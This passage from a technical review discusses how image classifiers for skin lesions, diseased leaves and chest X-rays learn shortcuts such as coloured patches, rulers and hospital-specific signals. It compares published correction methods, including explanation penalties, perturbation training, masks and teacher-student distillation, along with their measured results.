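The repair may also have introduced a new shortcut, with the classifier treating painted areas as a sign of a benign lesion. Only benign pictures had patches, so every painted area in the training data was in a benign picture. Nauta and colleagues find little evidence of this shortcut, but some of their results suggest it. Retraining raised specificity by 20 points on painted-out pictures and by only 5 on benign pictures that never had a patch. Painting random ovals into test pictures lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity by 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the original.

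However, this new shortcut can't explain most of the remaining errors. If the retrained classifier treated painted skin as a strong sign of a benign lesion, painting over part of a picture of a malignant lesion should have misled it as much as a patch did. In the control test, it didn't.

Nauta and colleagues propose adding randomly painted pictures to the training data if the problem arises. Pasting patches beside malignant lesions in the training pictures would address the unfamiliarity more directly, but they pasted patches only into test pictures.

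### Penalising reliance on the patch

The second correction leaves the pictures alone and adds a penalty to the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed such a penalty in 2017, in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) restate it in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. In the notation used for best-fit training, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i} \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, \big\| m_i \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x_i) \big\|^2\Big] + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

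The gradient $\nabla_x f_\theta(x_i)$ measures, for each pixel value, how quickly the classifier's output would change if that value changed slightly. The mask $m_i$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the gradient pixel by pixel, so only gradients inside the patch count. The last term is weight decay, with strength $\mu$.

Rieger and colleagues replace the gradient with contextual decomposition, as on the coloured digits, but penalise the whole patch $S_i$ instead of single pixels. In slightly simplified form, they minimise

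$$\sum_{i} \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, \big|\beta_{S_i}(x_i)\big|\Big],$$

where $\beta_{S_i}$ is now the patch's part of the score.

Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, describe how the decomposition splits each unit's value between the patch and the rest of the picture. Suppose that at one unit the patch contributes 3, the rest contributes −2, and the unit's offset is 1. The method divides the offset in proportion to the absolute values of the two contributions, so the patch gets 0.6 and the rest gets 0.4. The patch's part becomes 3.6 and the rest's becomes −1.6, which add up to the unit's value of 2. Similar rules apply at every layer up to the final score.

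The gradient penalty measures the effect of small changes to the image. Making a yellow patch slightly paler may hardly change the answer, because the patch is still easy to recognise, so the gradient can be small even if the answer depends entirely on the patch. The decomposition penalty can detect this dependence because it estimates the contribution of the whole patch.

Both penalties need a mask for each picture, and drawing thousands by hand would take a long time. Rieger and colleagues used a colour rule instead. A standard program divided each picture into segments of similar colour, and a patch usually formed its own segment. They calculated each segment's average colour, including its hue, saturation and brightness, and marked the segments that differed substantially from what they call a typical Caucasian skin tone. Nauta and colleagues reused these masks and found that some did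 not cover the whole patch. In pictures of darker skin, the rule could also mark the skin itself as a patch.

The results come from three runs of VGG16 with its early layers fixed. The second measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the classifier's cancer warnings that are correct.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all pictures | F1, all pictures |
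|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Pictures with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty (Ross) | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Decomposition penalty (Rieger) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The decomposition penalty gave the best result on every measure, but the gain was small. On pictures without patches, it raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Excluding the pictures with patches from training raised AUC to 0.88 without a penalty or an exact mask.

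These figures also don't show how much each classifier still depended on the patch. AUC is an average over pairs of malignant and benign pictures, so one can use the other two results to calculate the AUC for benign pictures with patches. If 46% of the benign pictures have patches, as in the count by Nauta and colleagues, that AUC is close to 1 for the untreated classifier and about 0.99 or higher for both penalised classifiers. Either the lesions in these pictures are easy to recognise, or the classifiers still used the patch. Only a test such as pasting patches beside malignant lesions could distinguish the two.

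Rieger and colleagues also show heat maps in which the penalised network gives the patches less importance, but this doesn't by itself prove that the network generalises better.

### A restricted comparison

The gradient penalty's poor result may be due more to the experiment than to the penalty itself. Training with the penalty requires calculating the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of memory, so Rieger and colleagues had to limit each training step to 16 pictures. They also had to keep the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, at 0.00001 because training failed at higher rates. They couldn't try a wider range of settings. For the other networks, they report a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand times larger.

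The learning rate may account for part of the difference. Nauta and colleagues trained their unpenalised classifier with a learning rate of 0.00001 and got an AUC of 0.89 on all pictures, compared with 0.93 for the untreated classifier in the table and 0.86 for the gradient penalty. This is only weak evidence, because the experiments differed in other ways, including the size of the pictures.

The published figures vary. For the same comparison on pictures without patches, the chapter by Singh and colleagues reports an AUC of 0.93 for the untreated network, 0.95 for the decomposition penalty and 0.76 for the gradient penalty. Two of the chapter's three authors also worked on the original study. Nauta and colleagues mention that the original study's results were later updated, which may explain the difference. The methods rank in the same order in both sets of figures, and the decomposition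 penalty raises the AUC by 0.02 in both. But the untreated network's AUC differs by 0.06 between the sets, three times the gain from the penalty.

### Where a penalty stops working

Heo and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a penalty on explanations applies only to the training pictures, so a classifier can satisfy it there and still rely on the coloured patch in other pictures.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let $p$ be the strength of the patch, from 0 for no patch to 1 for a full one, and suppose the patch adds

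$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

to the score for "benign". The slope of this curve is $6p(1-p)$, which is zero at both 0 and 1. If every training picture has either no patch or a full one, the gradient penalty is zero. Yet adding a full patch still raises the score by a whole point. The curve does all its climbing between the two values, where there are no training pictures. Contextual decomposition could detect this particular case, since it measures the patch's whole contribution, but it too checks only the training pictures.

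In one illustration, Heo and colleagues train a small network on points in a plane, with a rule against using the points' vertical position. With the gradient penalty alone, the decision boundary is almost vertical near each training point but bends in between. Adding strong weight decay straightens it. However, weight decay smooths the whole network's response, so the network can lose fine detail it needs to recognise a lesion.

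A proof for Gaussian processes, a statistical model for fitting smooth functions, shows that changing a feature the model is meant to ignore can still change the output, even if the slope along that feature is zero at every training point. The only way to prevent this is to make the whole function very smooth.

### Training against changes inside the patch

The third correction changes the pixels inside the patch during training and requires the classifier to keep giving the right answer. Heo and colleagues minimise

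$$\sum_{i} \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \epsilon \odot m_i),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a set of changes to the pixel values, none larger than $\kappa$, and the mask $m_i$ confines them to the patch. The second term is the highest loss that such changes can cause, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In the example with the curve, weakening the patch from 1 towards 0 would lower the score for "benign", so this loss would detect the reliance that the gradient penalty missed.

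Finding the most harmful change exactly is too hard, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations. The simplest adds random noise to the patch and averages the loss. Another searches for a harmful change in seven steps, each adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The third, interval bound propagation, calculates a range guaranteed to contain every possible score. If the lesion adds 2 to the score for "benign" and the patch can add anything from −3 to 3, the range is −1 to 5, and training uses the worst value, −1. In large networks, the range becomes too wide to be useful.

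They also prove an upper limit for this kind of training, again for Gaussian processes:

$$\big|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big| \le 2C\, \frac{a}{b}\, \delta_{max}\, f_{max},$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the irrelevant feature only. The ratio $a/b$ is larger for functions that can vary more quickly, and $\delta_{max}$ and $f_{max}$ are the largest change and the largest output. $C$ measures the gaps in training, as the greatest distance from any possible value of the feature to one where the classifier already has a low loss. Better training makes $C$ smaller, so it can reduce reliance on the patch without smoothing the whole function.

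The limit is less helpful when the irrelevant region has many pixels, because training can then try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. Heo and colleagues show this for random noise with a simple linear model. It has one relevant feature, whose random error has variance $1/K$, and $D$ irrelevant ones that each reveal the answer. After training, the relevant feature gets a weight of only

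$$\frac{K}{K+D}.$$

With $K = 10$, this figure is 91% with one irrelevant feature and 1% with a thousand. The noise in separate pixels averages out, so the model can still get the answer from the patch as a whole. They therefore combine perturbation training with the gradient penalty, which reduces the influence of every pixel.

No malignant picture in the ISIC data has a coloured patch, so the masks for those pictures are empty, and neither the penalties nor perturbation training covers the case of a patch beside a cancer. These methods train the classifier to recognise benign lesions without relying on the patch. A separate test is needed to show whether it also ignores a patch beside a cancer.

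### Which lesions the corrections help

Heo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch. The table shows the accuracy they reported for each group, as a percentage averaged over three runs. The last column averages the accuracy of the worst group in each run. It can be lower than any group's average because the worst group can differ between runs.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Worst group |
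|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Decomposition penalty | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Random noise | 62.3 | 97.8 | 71.0 | 55.2 |
| Search for harmful changes | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 64.4 |
| Guaranteed range | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| Range and gradient penalty | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 65.2 |

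All seven corrections reduced false alarms on benign lesions without a patch, but they also increased the number of missed cancers. The uncorrected network missed about 20 in 100 cancers, compared with 37 or 38 for the two penalties used alone and 28 to 32 for the other methods. A doctor might well reject that trade-off, even though every method except random noise improved worst-group accuracy.

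Much of the improvement could come from calling fewer lesions malignant. Based on the averages in the table, randomly changing 19% of the untreated network's cancer warnings to "benign" would make it right on about 64% of malignant lesions and 64% of benign ones without a patch. That is better than either penalty alone and about as good as either of the two stronger kinds of perturbation training, even though the network would have learned nothing new about skin. Raising the cut-off for a warning would normally work better than changing answers at random.

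The combined methods did better. The search with the gradient penalty averaged 70.0% accuracy over malignant lesions and benign ones without a patch, compared with 67.8% for the untreated network. The gain of about two points is some evidence of better recognition, but it is small compared with the variation between runs. The untreated network's accuracy on malignant lesions alone had a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

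Heo and colleagues also removed the patches from benign test pictures, filling them with an average colour. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.6% for the network trained with guaranteed ranges, and from 99.0% to 62.2% for the one trained by searching for harmful changes. Adding the gradient penalty to the guaranteed ranges gave 82.5%. Even after training meant to stop them from using the patch, these networks lost about 17 points or more without it. Nauta and colleagues' classifier, which had no such training, lost 21 points in a similar test. The comparison is rough because flat colour looks less like skin than inpainting does, and the standard deviations ranged from 9.5 to 17 points.

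### Why the measured gains differ

Rieger and colleagues found that the decomposition penalty raised AUC by 0.02 on images without patches. In tests by Heo and colleagues, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 5 points, and their best combination raised it by almost 12. Nauta and colleagues raised sensitivity on images with a patch by 32 points, while ordinary performance hardly changed.

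These results need not conflict, because they measure different things. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUC unchanged but can greatly raise worst-group accuracy, which depends on the cut-off. Pasting in a patch tests the classifier on a kind of image that the ordinary test set doesn't contain, so a correction can make a large difference there and almost none on the usual pictures.

The studies also used different networks. Rieger and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network that already had useful features from earlier training. Heo and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the skin pictures. They cite this difference and the choice of measure as the likely reasons the decomposition penalty did worse than they had expected. In their tests the two penalties scored almost the same, 60.9% and 60.2%, whereas Rieger and colleagues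 had found a large difference. Heo and colleagues also tested the gradient penalty more fairly, with four penalty strengths and four strengths of weight decay.

The choice of test pictures also matters. Rieger and colleagues give results for pictures without patches and for all pictures, Heo and colleagues separate the pictures into three groups, and Nauta and colleagues alter the pictures. All of the pictures come from the same archive, so none of these tests shows how well the corrected classifiers would work in a new clinic.

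Newer studies still use the patches as a test case. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* draws half of the mole pictures for its biased classifiers from those with patches. It also blends patches from other pictures into melanoma images. Because blended patches can be partly transparent, researchers can track how a classifier's answer changes as a patch becomes more opaque, rather than only comparing a full patch with none.

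*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) corrects a more recent network, EfficientNet-B4, in the setting of Rieger and colleagues. The researchers cover the patches by hand with clean skin from elsewhere in the picture. They compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning and an existing correction method, A-ClArC, and report that theirs reduces reliance on the patches. They count higher accuracy on the pictures with patches as an error. This is sensible because all of those pictures show benign lesions, so a classifier can do well on them by relying more on the patch.

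### Rulers beside malignant lesions

The archive contains at least one other shortcut, which signals a malignant diagnosis. Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or other measure in 13% of the malignant pictures and 5% of the benign ones, in what they call a very rough count. Doctors often add a ruler to show the size of a lesion they have diagnosed as cancerous.

A ruler is much weaker evidence than a patch. Based on these shares, about 300 of the 2,282 malignant pictures in that study and 970 of the 19,372 benign ones contain a ruler. A lesion with a ruler is therefore malignant in about 23% of cases, compared with 11% for all lesions. The networks still learned to use the rulers, including the one with the penalty on patches. Nauta and colleagues noticed the same thing by accident when, in a small number of pictures, their randomly painted ovals covered ruler marks and the predicted probability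 of malignancy dropped.

Relying on rulers is a problem even if it makes the classifier more accurate on the archive. The presence of a ruler reflects a doctor's existing judgement of the lesion, so a classifier that uses it partly reproduces that judgement instead of providing an independent assessment. The classifier may also raise a false alarm whenever a clinic measures a harmless mole.

The masks mark only the patches, so none of the three corrections makes the classifier ignore rulers. The colour rule that found the patches would probably miss some rulers, since a ruler can be a row of thin marks instead of a large coloured area. Somebody would have to notice the rulers and then write another rule to locate them.

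## Leaf scans and chest X-rays: experts mark the region that matters

An expert can mark the part of the picture that matters, such as the leaf or the lungs, and restrict the classifier to it, rather than marking one known shortcut as in the skin-lesion studies. This rules out every shortcut outside the marked region, including those nobody has noticed. It worked fairly well on scans of diseased leaves. On chest X-rays the results were mixed, and they cast doubt on the use of attribution maps to check whether a correction has worked.

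### Infected leaves and their background

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They sprayed plants with spores, cut discs two centimetres wide from the leaves of infected and healthy plants, and laid the discs on agar, a nutrient gel. They scanned each disc on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which records hundreds of narrow bands of light, some invisible to people, instead of only red, green and blue. The collection has 2,410 scans, and only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

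One network learned from the full scans and another from ordinary colour pictures made from three of the bands. Infected samples outnumber healthy ones by almost four to one, so the researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Guessing would score 50%. The network trained on full scans reached 99%, and the one trained on colour pictures reached 89%.

A score of 99% seemed suspicious for such a difficult task, so Schramowski and colleagues examined the attribution maps. The full-scan network's maps highlighted large areas of healthy leaves, but for infected leaves they highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements supported this, showing that the agar around infected discs reflected light differently from the agar around healthy ones. There is no agar in a field of sugar beet, so the 99% was a poor guide to how well the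 network would diagnose growing plants.

The researchers kept all five scans of each disc in the same set, either training or test, so that the network couldn't score well by recognising individual discs. The network can still use the agar, which indicates the disease in both sets.

### Restricting the classifier to the leaf

A plant biologist on the team looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers then made a mask for each scan that covered everything except the leaf. They penalised gradients inside the mask, much as in the skin-lesion studies, but at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

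They had no scans without the shortcut to test the result on, so they made some by replacing the background of the test scans with a uniform one. In one version it had the average values of the background in the training scans, and in the other the average values of the whole pictures. The table gives balanced accuracy over five rounds of training:

| Test pictures | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
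| Full scans, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Full scans, average background | 81% | 87% |
| Full scans, average of whole picture | 50% | 82% |
| Colour pictures, original background | 89% | 87% |

The corrected network lost 4 points on the original test scans, where the agar is a valid clue. It gained 6 points with one replacement background and 32 with the other, on which the uncorrected network had done no better than chance. Its maps highlighted the disease spots, and it could still classify infected leaves that had no visible symptoms.

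However, the corrected network's accuracy also fell without the agar, from 95% to 87% or 82%. It may still have used the agar a little, or the uniform background may have caused the drop because the training pictures had no such background. Schramowski and colleagues warn that altered test pictures can lower accuracy merely by being unfamiliar, which may also explain part of the uncorrected network's drop to 50%.

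The correction failed on the colour pictures. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, and none gave acceptable maps in all five rounds. They point out that the corrected full-scan network relied mainly on light outside the visible range, which the colour pictures don't contain. A penalty can discourage a network from using the background, but the network can only do without the background if the images contain enough other information.

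A second test used photographs of animals and buses in which only pictures of horses had a source tag in the corner. After the same kind of correction, the maps no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy also fell, from 78% to 73%. Without test photographs of horses that lack the tag, one can't tell whether the network had become better at recognising horses.

Schramowski and colleagues describe all this as a form of teaching called explanatory interactive learning. The program shows an expert its answer and the map that explains it, the expert marks what is wrong with the map, and training continues. For programs without gradients to penalise, the correction can be extra training pictures in which the marked pixels have random values but the label stays the same. They tested this on small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner that indicated the class. Adding one altered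 copy of each picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with a gradient penalty.

In the leaf experiment, the researchers only simulated the exchange with an expert, applying one judgement to every scan. They do not say how many rounds of correction a real expert would have to go through.

They also studied how people react to explanations. In an online study, 106 people watched a simulated program learn to classify pictures made of nine black or white squares, while its accuracy rose in stages from 50% to 100%. One group saw no explanations, a second saw red dots that came to mark the right squares, and a third saw red dots that came to mark the wrong ones. Trust in the program rose with its accuracy in the first two groups, but did not rise significantly in the third, even when every answer was correct.

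People therefore seem to treat the map as evidence of the rule behind the answers. The researchers did the same when they chose the strength of the leaf penalty by looking at the maps it produced. That is a safe way to choose only if better maps go with better accuracy on new pictures.

### Making the hospital predict the disease

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. "Saliency map" is another name for an attribution map. They say they initially assumed that the two go together. They built two sets of chest X-rays in which something other than the disease predicted the label.

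The first task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 90% of the others from the NIH collection. The researchers reversed these proportions in the test set, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with the colours of the digits. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, where the two collections differ visibly.

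The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the camera view (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front). In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the test set 90% had the other. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia, and the boxes served as masks.

The researchers compared five ways of using the masks. The simplest is to shuffle all the pixels outside the mask and train on the result. The training images then contain no intact shoulders or picture edges, but the test uses ordinary X-rays.

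Another, which they call ActDiff, shows the network both versions of each picture and penalises any difference in its internal response:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|h_\theta(x_{masked}) - h_\theta(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $x_{masked}$ is the picture with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and $h_\theta$ is the set of numbers the network computes shortly before its answer. If these numbers are the same for the original and shuffled pictures, nothing outside the mask can have affected the answer. An adversarial variant of the method has the same aim, but a second network is trained to predict from these numbers whether the picture was masked, while the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail.

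The last two methods penalise gradients outside the mask. One is Ross and colleagues' penalty, which was used in the skin-lesion studies. The other, GradMask, uses the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores.

The table shows test-set AUC, averaged over ten runs. In the "unrelated" columns, the hospital or view had no connection with the disease in either the training or the test data.

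| Training | Hospital, reversed | Hospital, unrelated | View, reversed | View, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Masked pictures | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

The network trained without GradMask had learned to go by the X-ray view, so it ranked most pairs of patients in the wrong order, with an AUC of 0.20. GradMask raised the AUC to 0.49, a large improvement but still no better than chance.

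With the hospitals reversed, three of the five methods helped, by between 0.03 and 0.07. Masked pictures gave the largest gain, but it was also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs. None of the methods came close to the 0.93 that the untreated network reached when hospital and disease were unrelated. The test sets differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that collecting sick and healthy patients evenly from each hospital, where possible, will help more than any of these rules.

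When there was no shortcut to remove, the rules improved scores by at most 0.01 and sometimes lowered them sharply. In the pneumonia task, training on masked pictures reduced the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

### How much of this is due to the settings

The most striking drop in AUC, from 0.93 to 0.63 with ActDiff, came mostly from a badly chosen penalty strength. The researchers had tried strengths only down to 0.0001. When they tried far smaller values, the AUC returned to 0.93. In the pneumonia task, the same extended search gave only 0.61, against 0.76 for the untreated network. Viviano and colleagues suspect that ActDiff has a strong effect there even at tiny strengths because the masks are small.

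That is hard to believe, since the selected strength was practically zero, about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. A similar result with the reversed views is even harder to explain by the penalty. The selected strength was about $10^{-12}$, and the network scored 0.71, slightly more than with the ordinary penalty and far above the untreated network's 0.20. Some other difference in training probably produced much of the gain. One candidate is the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than the untreated network's.

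The score of 0.57 for the Ross penalty may be misleading too. In both reversed tasks, the search selected the lowest penalty strength it allowed, 0.0001, which may have had little effect. For the camera views, the penalised and untreated networks had the same learning rate and almost identical scores, 0.21 and 0.20. For the hospitals, the penalised network had a learning rate about twelve times lower and did much worse than the untreated one. The skin-lesion comparison by Rieger and colleagues had a similar weakness.

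All of these searches used validation pictures with the correlation reversed, which an engineer wouldn't normally have. Viviano and colleagues therefore repeated the reversed tasks with validation pictures that had the same correlation as the training set, and fixed every penalty strength at 1. In the hospital task, all the networks scored at least 0.93 on the validation pictures, but between 0.59 and 0.78 on the reversed test set. In the pneumonia task, no network scored above 0.43 on the test set. Training on masked pictures, which has no penalty strength to choose, did best in both tasks.

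Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same problem with the invariance penalty on coloured digits. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing the settings using pictures from a different source, such as another hospital. Nobody has to know which shortcuts differ between the sources, as long as some do.

### Better maps without better accuracy

To compare a map with an expert's mask, the researchers selected the map's strongest pixels, taking as many as the mask contains. They then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in at least one of the two. If the mask has 100 pixels and the map's top 100 include 50 of them, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Perfect agreement scores 1.

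They calculated this for three kinds of map. The first uses gradients at the picture itself, and the second, integrated gradients, averages them along a path from a black picture to the real one. The third, occlusion, blanks out one square of the picture at a time and records how much the classifier's answer changes.

The assumption held fairly well in an artificial test, where networks had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. During training, a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer. Across all the runs, networks whose maps agreed better with the crosses also did better when the box changed sides. One exception was the network trained on masked pictures, which learned the task although its map still highlighted the box.

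On the X-rays, closer agreement with the regions experts marked no longer went with better classification, most clearly for pneumonia. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while agreement measured by integrated gradients fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best agreement on the simple gradient map, 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the untreated network, but its AUC was no better than chance. A doctor who used those maps to choose between GradMask and ActDiff would therefore have picked the less accurate classifier.

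The results are less clear in the hospital task, where the connection between average agreement and AUC depends on the kind of map. The three methods with the highest AUC also had the three highest agreement scores under integrated gradients. Under occlusion, however, the network trained on masked pictures had the lowest agreement of all six, at 0.38, although its AUC was the highest. When the researchers plotted every run separately, they found no positive relation between agreement and AUC in either X-ray task.

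The maps were somewhat informative, since untreated networks had better maps and higher AUC when they learned from data without the shortcut. In the hospital task, their agreement under integrated gradients was 0.42 without the correlation and 0.33 with it. A poor map may therefore be reason to suspect a classifier. A good map is much weaker evidence after a correction that acts on the map directly, because the network may have changed its gradients without learning more about the disease.

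Viviano and colleagues offer some reasons why a mask can fail. A convolutional network applies its filters everywhere, so it can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to it outside. The shortcut may also lie inside the mask. A different camera view changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the part in the expert's box, so excluding the shoulders can't remove the shortcut.

They trained on 5,542 X-rays for one task and 2,696 for the other, the shifts were severe, and all the real pictures were medical. They therefore call for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that maps and generalisation are unrelated.

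### Shortcuts in real hospital data

The artificial correlations imitate a problem that researchers had already found in existing collections. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia classifiers work at hospitals that did not supply their training images. According to Viviano and colleagues, they found that the networks picked up hospital-specific signals and that maps often highlighted the patient's shoulder.

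In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that recent systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays also relied on confounding factors instead of signs of illness. The systems had seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals. The researchers used explanation techniques to show this reliance, so such techniques can help find shortcuts. They also caution that testing on outside data isn't enough to show that a system relies on signs of the disease.

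Some of these shortcuts are confined to one part of the image. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) gives the example of text printed on the X-ray, and notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. Other shortcuts, such as image sharpness or contrast, have no separate region that a mask could exclude, as with the coloured digits. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that test whether sharpness or contrast alone can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest. Either one could in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, but the researchers found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals.

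### Asking an expert about altered pictures

Size is another property that a mask can't exclude. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses microscope pictures of rat ovaries, which toxicologists examine to test whether a chemical harms fertility. Follicles are the small sacs around egg cells, and the task is to tell those that are growing from those that haven't started. Biologists decide by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, and size alone is enough to classify 82% of the 1,507 pictures correctly. A heat map would highlight the follicle whether the network was using its size or its cells.

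Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, replaces the map with a second picture. A generative model alters the original just enough to change the classifier's answer. If the classifier relies on size, the altered picture may show a larger follicle with the same cells. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label, so the classifier learns from a large follicle that isn't growing. The teacher needs to know about follicles but doesn't have to guess the shortcut beforehand.

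The researchers measured accuracy separately for large and small follicles of each type and averaged the four results. A classifier that used only size would score 50%. The original classifier scored 65.9% and the corrected one 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for the best of the older methods. On pictures of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, where differences between scanners and stains are the shortcut, an older method scored 81.3%, slightly better than the corrected classifier's 78.7%. All the older methods had an advantage because Bender and colleagues gave them labels showing which pictures contained the shortcut.

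The share of altered pictures that the teacher accepts also helps in choosing settings. If the teacher agrees that most of the alterations change the class, the classifier is probably using the right feature. Held-out pictures are a poor guide for choosing settings when they contain the same shortcut as the training pictures.

In most of the experiments, however, the teacher was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone who has such data could train the classifier on it directly. The researchers tested human judgement only on artificial pictures of a grey square on a grey background, where it improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from the judgements and not just from the extra pictures.

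The method also depends on the quality of the generator. With one older generator, accuracy on the lymph-node pictures was 55.3%, the same as without correction, and with two others it fell to about 50%. Some older generators tend to change only small areas of a picture, so they can miss a shortcut that covers a large area.

### Learning from a small clean collection

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, ask the expert to select pictures instead of marking them. They train a "specialist teacher" network on a small set of pictures that lack the shortcut, and a student network on the remaining pictures, which contain it. The student's loss grows when it gets a label wrong or when its predictions differ from the teacher's.

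The method compares the student with the teacher at several depths of the network, because different shortcuts appear at different depths. Small classifiers attached to the inner layers show what each layer would predict, and the student has to match the teacher there as well as in its final answer. When Boland and colleagues added faint random noise to every X-ray of one class, the network became overconfident in its earliest layers. When they added a small square instead, it became overconfident only in later layers.

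Their main X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung. The teacher learned from 20% of the training pictures and the student from the other 80%, in which the shortcut always matched the label. The table compares the student's AUC with that of an untreated network and of one trained on pictures without the added shortcut:

| Shortcut in training | Test pictures | Untreated | Student | Trained without shortcut |
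|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shortcut equally common in both classes | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Noise | No shortcut | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Noise | Another hospital | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Square in fixed place | Shortcut equally common in both classes | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Square in fixed place | No shortcut | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Square in fixed place | Another hospital | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

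The student nearly matched the network trained without the shortcut, both for the noise and for the square. A common form of data augmentation, pasting pieces of other pictures into each training picture, worked almost as well against the square, with an AUC of 0.74 on clean pictures, but reached only 0.61 against the noise. Training the student to match only the teacher's final answer was much less effective, giving an AUC of 0.61 instead of 0.69 when the noise was equally common in both classes.

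The noise still had some influence on the student, whose sensitivity differed by 38 percentage points between X-rays where the noise agreed with the label and X-rays where it didn't. The gap was 100 points for the untreated network and 13 points for the network trained without the shortcut.

These shortcuts were artificial. The method also needs a clean collection to train the teacher, although it can be small. On skin pictures, a teacher trained on only 56 images made the student rely much less on the shortcut. The clean pictures can come from another hospital, but then the teacher needs more of them. A teacher trained on about 400 X-rays from a different institution helped less than one trained on about 140 from the student's own collection.

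The collection also has to be very clean. Boland and colleagues added each shortcut to a small share of the teacher's positive pictures. A square in a random place did little harm even at 15%, but the noise and the fixed square reduced the student's accuracy at only 5%. They advise removing the most obvious shortcuts first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. A person can see those, but faint scanner noise is much harder to notice, and a network learns it easily.

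## Birds and cars: what happens when an image has several shortcuts

A single X-ray can contain a hospital logo, a treatment device and scanner noise, and each may predict the diagnosis. Yet researchers mostly test corrections on pictures with one known shortcut. They usually use a collection called Waterbirds, where naming the shortcut and labelling the pictures that contradict it works well. On photographs with two shortcuts, the same corrections often make the classifier do worse when the unnamed shortcut is misleading.

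### Waterbirds and its rare groups

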